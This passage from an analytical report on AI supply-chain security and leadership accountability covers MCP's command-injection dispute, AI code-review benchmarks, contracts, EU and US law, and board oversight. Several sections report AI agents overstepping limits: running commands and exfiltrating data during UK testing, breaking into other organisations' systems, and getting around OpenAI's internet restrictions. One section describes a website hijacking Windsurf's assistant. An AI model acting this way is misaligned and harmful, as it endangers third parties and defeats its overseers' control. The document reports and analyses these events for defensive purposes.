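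Claude was not a fully independent adviser, because Anthropic had also made the model behind the attack, and models from one developer tend to make similar mistakes. Running the code gave Demir evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it was risky. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* notes that the agent could briefly run commands inside his container, though it did not escape or obtain credentials. If he had run the code directly on an ordinary laptop, he could have become the attack's first victim.

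The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) credits a human maintainer with catching the code. Press accounts give Demir a larger role, and nobody can tell whether the maintainer would have refused the code without his warning. The institute examined all 122 runs of the test and found no successful attack of this kind, so it was not reporting one failure and leaving out successes. But stopping the code depended on a stranger who happened to look, and the institute writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance.

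Nobody was approving the agent's actions as it took them. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute now plans to monitor tests as they run and to restrict internet access.

### AI as a reviewer

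If people miss rare or subtle faults, an organisation could have an AI agent review each change as well. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SecPRBench, to measure how well this works. They collected 265 changes that had introduced real security flaws into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent received the change, its description and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. An agent earned credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw, as judged by another language model.

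The AI reviewers found between 32.5 percent (MiniMax M3) and 78.1 percent (Grok 4.6) of the flaws. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three-quarters, and the differences among the top four were not statistically significant. Developers had originally accepted all 265 changes in the benchmark, so a tool that finds most of these flaws could add a lot to existing review. But the benchmark leaves out every flaw that people caught before release, so the results do not show that AI reviewers are better than people.

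All eight models together missed 23 flaws. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives the number they would have missed if their errors were independent:

265 × 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.05

The four best models together found 241 flaws, and adding the other four raised the total by only one. If the models' misses had been independent, together they would probably have found every flaw. The agents did not see each other's reports, so trust cannot explain why they missed the same flaws. Some flaws must have been hard for all of them.

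In 68 percent of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used download tool, left the program pointing to memory it had already released. All eight agents flagged the right file, but four said the program failed to release the memory, and the GPT agents reported a logic error. A human reader who follows such a report might find the real flaw, or might fix the wrong problem and stop looking.

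The agents' combined recall fell from about 70 percent when a flaw's cause was in one file to under 40 percent when it was spread over five or more. Yang and colleagues studied accidental flaws, but an attacker could spread malicious code over several files on purpose. Attackers can also write persuasive descriptions, which can bias AI reviewers, according to earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite.

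Specialised review software had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported no flaws. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. It found six flaws that no model had found in ordinary review, but each of those reports listed more than a dozen findings. Somebody would have to read every finding, and the benchmark does not measure how many were false alarms.

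### Whether requiring human oversight makes systems safer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by making a faulty system seem safe and letting the blame for its mistakes fall on the person who was supposed to catch them.

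His criticism applies well to approval prompts. A clerk who approves 200 requests a day has little time for each, rarely sees an attack and may have only the agent's own account of what it is doing. A law that requires a person's approval changes none of this. If a bad payment goes through, the record will show that the clerk approved it, even if nobody could have reviewed the requests reliably.

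The skill reviewers and Demir are harder to fit into Green's argument because they did catch attacks. They knew what they were looking for, could watch the code run and had time to investigate. The maintainer was able to stop the change by refusing it. Green could fairly answer that few workplaces provide these conditions. Liu and colleagues' experts reviewed a few hundred preselected skills, and nobody had assigned Demir to check anything.

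Green does not rule out a role for people, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before it relies on either. The insurer could apply the same rule by testing its clerks with planted bad payment requests before it lets the assistant make payments. If the clerks caught all of 60 planted requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent. If they missed a third, the insurer would do better to lower the payment limit or send them fewer requests than to keep counting their approval as a safeguard.

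## Contracts and legal duties between suppliers and deployers

The motor insurer can test its own clerks with planted payment requests, but it can't test the model company's engineers or read the code on the price-data company's server. For anything its suppliers control, the insurer relies on what they have agreed to do and what the law requires.

### Why responsibility falls between the parties

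Preventing harm often takes information held by different companies. The price-data company knows when it changes how it calculates a price, but not whether a customer uses that price to settle claims or to fill in a brochure. The insurer knows what a wrong price would cost a claimant, but it can't see the change. Each can fairly say it lacked the information to prevent the harm.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, calls such areas grey zones. Its examples include hosted models, outsourced data labelling, and joint projects whose partners share data or models without jointly managing the risk. Its survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations. Fourteen (78 percent) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28 percent) said their organisation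 had changed vendors over trust or compliance. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share with limited or partial visibility could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 94 percent.

### The dispute over MCP's local connection

In 2026 a security vendor and the creator of MCP publicly disagreed about who should fix a weakness in software that thousands of developers use for free. In MCP's local connection, called stdio, the agent's software starts the server on the same machine by running a command that someone has to supply.

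OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April, calls this design a critical, systemic vulnerability. The official MCP development kits, which most developers build on, run whatever command they receive. According to ITPro, OX noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source tool that let users configure a local server. OX's team entered an ordinary system command in place of the server configuration. The tool returned an error because no MCP server had started, but the command had already run. OX first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, another software supplier, then traced the behaviour to the original MCP code.

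OX put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. It counted about 7,000 publicly accessible servers and ran commands on six live commercial platforms. The largest figures probably overstate the danger, because an attacker can exploit the design only by influencing the command. For example, a company whose staff write the command into a protected settings file counts toward the download total, but outsiders have no way to enter their own command.

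Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design, telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because users must approve the change to the settings file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's claim that Anthropic also called the design a secure default and made developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. The main argument was that a universal standard should not restrict what developers can run.

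The argument about user approval is strongest for code editors that ask before adding a server. The editor Windsurf didn't ask. A malicious website could get Windsurf's assistant to add a command to the settings, and Windsurf ran it immediately. OX says this was the only editor it could attack without any action by the user, so the fault seems to lie mainly with Windsurf. Approval also offers no protection in a web tool like GPT Researcher if the attacker is the one entering the command.

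The Model Context Protocol project's security policy explains that starting a local server means running its program, so a malicious server can already run any code. The policy says the local connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. However, the project's *MCP client security requirements for local server* obliges the makers of agent software to show the user the full command and ask for consent before a one-click installation.

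OX wanted the development kits to run only servers declared in advance, or only commands on an approved list. It claims that one such change would instantly protect every downstream project. This is doubtful, because OX itself got past a list of approved commands in a product called Upsonic by adding arguments to npx, a standard tool that downloads and runs packages. Many MCP servers start through npx, so a central list would probably have to allow it. Downstream projects would also have to install the new version before it could protect them.

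A central fix could still have saved a lot of duplicated work. OX counted more than 200 affected open-source projects. If 200 projects each needed two days to write and test their own check, the total would be 400 working days. Users of any project that did nothing would also stay exposed.

Most of the burden fell on downstream projects and their users. OX made more than 30 disclosures, mostly to individual projects. Of the ten affected products it listed in April, three had a patch, six had only been reported, and one, Upsonic, had a warning. OX advised users of unpatched products to disable them or keep outsiders' input away from them. Anthropic updated its security policy to urge caution with local connections and, according to ITPro, to stress that developers are responsible for securing their code. OX objected that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers,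 could not be expected to find and fix the flaw themselves. OX had a commercial interest in the dispute because it had added detection of the flaw to its own products.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, supports parts of both positions. It calls for careful work by developers and a clearer specification. It also warns that a server the user has approved can often gain new abilities without another request for consent, which weakens any defence that relies on the user's permission.

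It is also unclear who would have owed developers a fix. According to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), Anthropic donated MCP to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year after releasing it in November 2024. OX still addressed its demands to Anthropic. Developers who simply download a free protocol have no contract requiring either organisation to fix it. In an opinion piece, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues that the July 2026 revision shifted even more of the work of enforcing security to developers.

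### What a contract can require

A paying customer can ask more of a supplier than a user of free software can. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends contract terms on model security, notice of updates, audit rights and human intervention in high-impact decisions. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance by agencies from eight countries published by New Zealand's NCSC, adds continuity of service and limits on using the customer's data for training.

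| Term | What the insurer could request | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | A current AI bill of materials from the price-data company | The list omits a component the supplier doesn't know about |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of changes to the model or the way prices are calculated | The supplier changes something by accident |
| Older version | Six months' access to the previous model | A fault in the supplier's servers affects both versions |
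| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of discovery | The supplier doesn't discover the incident |
| Audit rights | Records of the code that ran on the price server | The records are incomplete |
| Human intervention | A way to pause the assistant and hold its payments, plus a contact on call | Nobody questions a wrong decision |

If the contract defines a change as only new model weights, the supplier would not have to give notice when it edits a built-in prompt or moves the model to different hardware. The notice period also has to be long enough for the insurer to run the large test needed to detect a small drop in accuracy.

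Incident notices can arrive too late if each company waits until its own deadline. Suppose a warning has to pass from the makers of the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM, then to a framework developer and finally to the insurer. If each of the three senders takes 72 hours, the insurer learns of the incident after nine days. LiteLLM's attackers took less than five days to get from the altered scanner to the altered package. With a 24-hour limit, the warning would take three days at most. The insurer could have learned even sooner by following public security notices itself, because Trivy's makers published theirs within a day.

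Both parties must act to fulfil the term on human intervention. The supplier can provide a way to pause the system, but only the insurer can give a clerk enough time to reconsider a refused claim and the authority to reverse the refusal.

A contract also settles who pays when these measures fail. Suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If the insurer pays its supplier £60,000 a year and an unannounced change causes it to overpay claims by £400,000, it recovers at most £60,000 and bears the other £340,000. The supplier has good reason to insist on a cap, because the same error can reach all its customers at once. If 10,000 customers each lost £400,000, their claims would total £4 billion.

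### Why small buyers and users of free components get less

A small business usually accepts a model supplier's standard terms online. The supplier would have to spend money to keep an old model running or host an inspection, but would lose very little if one small customer left. RUSI notes that users may lack the bargaining power and technical knowledge to demand more, while suppliers can reasonably answer that they are only one part of the supply chain.

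A deployer that uses a free component may have nobody to negotiate with. Common open-source licences provide the software "as is", without a warranty, and the author of the insurer's damage-assessment skill may be known only by a username. The NSA says many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. A project can also fix a flaw without telling anyone. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports a complaint by Pillar Security researchers that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, did this and left users of vulnerable versions unaware of the risk.

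Some free projects do promise notice. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project said that three features it was retiring would keep working for at least twelve months. This gives developers time to adapt, but they probably couldn't sue if the project removed the features sooner. The insurer could buy a supported version of a free component where one exists, or join other insurers in negotiating with a large supplier.

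### What the law requires in December 2026

Legislation can secure terms that a small buyer could not negotiate. Suppose the insurer has a subsidiary in Ireland, so that EU law applies to part of its business.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding since January 2025 | Most financial firms |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Binding since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models |
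| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 25 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties binding since September 2026; most others from December 2027 | Makers of software and hardware products |
| California's 2025 privacy regulations | Binding, with deadlines in stages | Businesses that meet certain thresholds |
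| US NIST and CISA guidance | Advice, unless a contract or another rule makes it compulsory | Buyers and suppliers |
| Eight-country guidance | Advice | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |

DORA would probably help the subsidiary most, although it is not an AI law. Article 30 requires a financial firm's contracts for digital services to describe the service and oblige the supplier to help with incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also secure audit rights, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends. Claims handling would probably count as important. The subsidiary could tell the model company that it can't lawfully sign without these terms. However, the duty falls on the financial firm, so a supplier can refuse the terms without breaking the law, though it may lose the sale.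 The free skill has no contract to which the firm could add such terms.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation covering the model's capabilities and limits, the technical requirements for using it, and the type and origin of its training data. The insurer should qualify, since it built its assistant and uses it under its own name. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but Article 53 doesn't entitle the insurer to 30 days' warning of a change or to continued access to an old version. Providers of free, open models are exempt from this duty if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

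Article 25 of the EU AI Act determines who has a provider's duties when several companies contribute to a high-risk AI system. A company takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers that specifies the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the requirement would not cover many of the suppliers that are hardest to hold accountable.

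Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

These high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

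The insurer's assistant may never fall under them, because the Act's entry for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not the handling of motor claims. The EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which could well include a refusal to pay a large claim. Where the law permits such decisions, it usually gives the person a right to human intervention.

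The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also inform affected users. From December 2027 they will have to check the third-party components they use and keep a component list, but they don't have to give the list to customers. The Act could cover a commercial coding agent the insurer installs, but generally not a service it only uses online, such as its hosted model. Free software that volunteers develop outside any business is mostly exempt.

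The United States has no single law on AI and cybersecurity. The Future of Privacy Forum lists guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on managing suppliers, and questions from the cybersecurity agency CISA for software buyers. Some federal requirements bind companies through procurement, such as those for defence contractors and for cloud services that government agencies use.

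Some state rules go further. California's regulations cover automated decisions, vendor accountability and compulsory cybersecurity audits. In New York, the financial regulator's 2025 guidance explains an existing, binding cybersecurity regulation but adds no duties of its own. The Forum therefore overstates the guidance when it describes it as "requiring" firms to assess AI models and confirm where training data came from.

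RUSI says Britain relies mainly on guidance for software suppliers, including a voluntary code of practice. British financial regulators have their own outsourcing rules, so the insurer's main business also has binding duties.

### How the recommendations differ

The eight-country guidance focuses on what one organisation can do. It recommends obtaining component lists, having suppliers report incidents when they discover them, and writing shared responsibilities into contracts. It also recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before use. The insurer could start much of this immediately but would need its suppliers' cooperation for the rest.

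Plexal and GCSCC pay more attention to suppliers' motives, calling for financial, regulatory and reputational incentives, clearer accountability for each component, and possibly a role for insurance. This addresses the problem of bargaining power more directly, but they don't say which party should be liable for which failure. In the MCP dispute, for example, they give no rule for dividing the cost among the protocol's owners, the makers of agent software and the companies that deploy it.

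Both documents recommend AI bills of materials and building on existing cybersecurity practice. RUSI proposes voluntary standards for low-risk uses, and stricter duties that extend further up the supply chain for defence and critical infrastructure. Matching requirements to risk seems more sensible than applying the same ones to a text-summarising tool and a payments agent.

### Whether disclosure duties change outcomes

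Critics can reasonably object that such duties produce documents instead of security. The study of bills of materials on Hugging Face suggests that a supplier can provide a valid component list with little useful information. The US government has accepted part of this objection. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its requirement that federal software suppliers sign a standard security statement, calling the process burdensome and unproven, though agencies may still ask for one.

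Broad statistics don't show whether guidance on suppliers reduces breaches. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, about 30 percent of breaches in 2025 originated with third parties, twice the share of two years earlier. Years of guidance did not prevent the rise, but companies also came to rely more on outside suppliers, so the share might have risen even further without it.

Research on older disclosure rules is more encouraging. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used differences in when US states adopted these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The effect is modest, and identity theft differs from model poisoning because the victim can act on a warning, for example by freezing their credit.

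Publicity also seems to make software companies repair flaws sooner. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that public disclosure of a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But disclosure did not bring a quick fix for every product in the MCP dispute. These findings support duties to tell someone about a specific problem they can act on more than duties to produce routine documents that nobody reads.

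There seems to be no comparable study of AI supply chains. The Cyber Resilience Act could make one possible, because its reporting duties cover products but not most purely online services. If the authorities publish enough data, researchers could compare how quickly exploited flaws were fixed in products and in those services, before and after the duties begin in September 2026. If the speed improved more for products, that would be evidence that the duties work, provided nothing else changed for only one group at the same time.

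## Leadership accountability inside organisations

A contract can require the model supplier to warn the motor insurer within 24 hours, but someone at the insurer still has to decide how to respond. Engineers and scanners can inform this decision and several others like it, but they do not settle them.

| Decision | What technical staff can report | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
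| Which suppliers to depend on | Test scores, known flaws and prices | Whether to pay for a second model in case the first fails |
| How much an agent may do alone | Its error rate on past claims | Which errors a clerk must be able to correct first |
| What risk to accept | The likely loss from a hijacked agent | How much of that loss the firm and its customers should bear |
| When to stop a system | An alert, and how reliable such alerts are | Whether to stop before anyone has confirmed the attack |
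| Whom to tell | Whose data the logs show as exposed | Whether to warn people while the facts are uncertain |

Managers can make some of these choices in advance. Suppose an alert suggests that someone has hijacked the claims assistant, and investigating will take a day. Switching the assistant off costs the £200 a day it saves in clerks' time, while a hijacked assistant could pay out £25,000. If p is the probability that the alert is right, stopping is cheaper when

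p × £25,000 > £200, or p > 0.008

The insurer should therefore stop the assistant even if the chance of a real attack is only 1 percent. Engineers can estimate that chance, though their estimate for an unfamiliar attack may be little better than a guess. If managers have agreed the rule beforehand, the engineer on the night shift can apply it without waiting for a director's approval.

The answer changes when a company does not bear the whole loss. If customers bore nine-tenths of the £25,000 and the insurer ignored their share, it would keep the assistant running until p reached 8 percent. This is a strong argument for holding leaders accountable for harm to others.

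### What the guidance asks of executives and boards

The Future of Privacy Forum wants boards and executives to understand the risks specific to AI supply chains, and recommends a committee of legal, security and business leaders to decide how much risk to accept from outside AI components and autonomous agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes a similar team, along with executive training, a separate body to oversee ethics and risk, and plans for losing a supplier. It also asks executives to find out where their organisation and its vendors use AI.

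The strictest advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. It calls for written policies that specify who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. It advises that the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that organisations should be ready to cut back an agent's access after failures. In separate guidance in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for explicit limits on what agents may plan and do alone, and a way to halt them.

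The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would stop the insurer from letting its assistant enter payments or read medical reports. An executive who allows either use is accepting a risk that the agencies advise against, and ought to record the reason and who is responsible for the risk.

The agencies address organisations in general and assign no duties specifically to boards. The other two bodies rely heavily on committees, which can weaken accountability if every member assumes that another is watching. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of this problem between companies, but it can arise just as easily within one. A committee can set the payment limit, but one named person should have the authority to switch the assistant off. None of the three bodies offers evidence that its advice to executives reduces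 breaches.

### Where leaders have legal duties

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 makes boards legally responsible for some of these decisions. It covers mainly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 20 requires management bodies to approve and oversee their organisation's security measures, including supply chain security, and to take training (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). EU countries must also make it possible to hold management bodies liable when the organisation breaks the rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability. Managers of organisations the directive calls essential may also be temporarily banned from management, according to *NIS 2 Management Liability*, a guide by the vendor Bastion.

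For essential organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to EduVerse's *NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555)*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €40 million. It would also have 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident. NIS2 does not list insurance among its sectors, but DORA makes the board of the insurer's Irish subsidiary ultimately responsible for its technology risks.

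US securities law concentrates on what listed companies tell investors. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that require a company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Annual reports must also describe how the board oversees cyber risk, but a company with weak oversight complies if it describes that oversight accurately.

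The SEC tested a more personal form of accountability in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. According to The Hacker News' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case After Years* (2025), the SEC alleged that the company had overstated its security practices and understated known risks. *SEC Enforcement* (2025) notes that charging a security chief was unusual, and that the SEC also tried to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. In July 2024 a judge rejected that theory and most of the other claims, but allowed the fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website to continue.

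The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, but in November the SEC dropped the case permanently. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the SEC did not explain in the dismissal what had changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as a discretionary decision that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. No court decided whether SolarWinds or Brown had misled investors.

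Shareholders sued the directors, although the SEC did not. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became public. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, and the judge found that the shareholders had not shown this.

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law, SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain computing threshold. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed also requires the auditor to assess whether the company has given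 senior staff enough power to carry out its safety rules.

Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue, compared with 2 percent under NIS2. For the leading developers, the percentage is far lower. The law also focuses on catastrophes. Under the Senate's definitions, developers would not have to report a password theft like the one in the LiteLLM attack. They would have to report an agent's break-in at another company only in limited circumstances, for example if the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

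Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted broader commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The controls should prevent models from hacking other systems, so the accord is more relevant to the 2026 intrusions than the Illinois law is.

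*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard points out that it is not a new law. The accord also sets no common auditor or test method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories accept that governments may later turn the commitments into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

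### Microsoft's security culture

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on Microsoft is the most detailed public account of leadership failure at a major technology supplier. It examined a 2023 intrusion in which a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The US government had set up the board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate major incidents. The report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

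In a particularly damaging decision described in the board's report, Microsoft stopped replacing these signing keys by hand in 2021 because the process had contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic replacement and no alert for old keys, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. The technology for replacing keys existed, and the board found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also knew for months that its public explanation of the theft was inaccurate before correcting it.

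The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors take direct charge of reform. In May 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities. By September it said the equivalent of 34,000 engineers were working on the programme. In July 2025 attackers still broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, using flaws that an earlier update had not fully fixed.

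That attack involved a different product, so it does not prove that the reforms failed. Nobody knows how many intrusions the reforms prevented. The investigation is good evidence of how one intrusion happened. But investigators who start from a disaster will usually find management failures, and some companies with similar failures may have had no disaster. The government dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, which removed the body best placed to examine the next case.

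### Whether board oversight prevents breaches

Statistical studies cover more companies but make it hard to separate cause from correlation. In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (2016), Julia Higgs and colleagues found that US companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach than those without one. The link weakened as committees became more established.

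The committees probably did not cause the breaches. Companies that expect attacks have more reason to form a committee, and a new committee may uncover intrusions that nobody had noticed. A company with fewer intrusions can therefore report more of them if it detects a larger share. More encouragingly, Juhee Kwon and colleagues found in 2013 that companies with a technology executive in top management were less likely to report breaches. But such companies may also have had better engineers, or been worse at detecting intrusions.

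Research suggests that the benefit of security technology depends on how an organisation uses it. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), by Corey Angst and colleagues, covers more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 recorded breaches from 2005 to 2013. Having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better in hospitals that the researchers classed as substantive adopters, which built the technology into their work, than in symbolic adopters, which bought it mainly for appearances. However, the researchers inferred which group a hospital belonged to from features such as size, age and ownership, and did not observe what managers did.

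In a 2014 study of US healthcare organisations, Kwon and Johnson found that security investments made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures. The association was weaker when regulation had forced the investment. Managers may take more care over measures they choose themselves, or regulators may push hardest on organisations that were already weak.

NIS2 may allow a better test, because in most of its sectors it applies to companies with about 50 or more employees. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below that size, which should otherwise be similar. Because the directive makes the larger companies report more, researchers would need a measure that does not depend on the companies' own reports, such as stolen files that criminals publish.

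### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their agents' intrusions

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused valuable work in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The responses also included reassigning engineers from other projects. Decisions that delay a company's main product usually need its most senior leaders, and technical controls such as sandboxes and scanners cannot make them.

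OpenAI and Anthropic both acted only after the damage was done. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic announced its models' intrusions on 30 July, although the evaluations dated back to April. Earlier monitoring would have given both companies' leaders a chance to intervene sooner.

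OpenAI also gave Australia late notice. A pause can prevent the next intrusion, but it doesn't help an organisation that an agent has already reached. That organisation has to check its records and replace any exposed credentials, but may not know to do so until somebody tells it. Delaying notice until the facts are certain, as leaders may want to do, leaves other people exposed.

OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run, and within days it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal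 report carried by Reuters.

OpenAI's leaders may have learned to stop quickly, or they may have restarted in August before the controls were ready. The public evidence fits either explanation. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the judgement to the people who stand to lose from a delay. The board committee and outside auditor in the White House accord could check such judgements if they can see the evidence and the committee can refuse a restart.

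### Blame, box-ticking and evidence that directors cannot judge

Sceptics doubt that more accountability would make organisations safer. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared during the case that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses. A board that sees fewer written warnings may believe it faces fewer risks. Organisations can also respond to legal duties with a yearly training session and a signed policy, and change nothing else. Kwon and Johnson's results on compulsory investment give this worry some support.

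Lawmakers can reduce the fear of blame by punishing concealment more heavily than honest mistakes. US aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots can report errors to NASA in confidence, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Illinois takes a smaller step. Large developers must let staff report concerns anonymously, send those staff monthly updates and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These rules make it harder for a middle manager to keep bad news from the board.

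The objection that leaders depend on technical evidence they cannot judge is harder to answer. A director who hears that a scanner catches 98 percent of malicious skills may not think to ask how many safe ones it flags. One scanner flagged nearly a quarter of them. A day of training will not teach that director to assess a backdoor test or the design of a sandbox.

Directors can ask for evidence that takes less expertise to interpret. The insurer's board could ask how many planted payment requests the clerks caught last quarter, and watch a drill in which staff switch off the assistant, cancel its access tokens and process claims by hand. If the drill takes six hours because nobody knows who may give the order, any director can understand the problem. But the drill wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the model, so the board would still need specialists to look for one.

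Those specialists also need some independence from the managers whose work they examine. The Illinois Senate's text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the following year.
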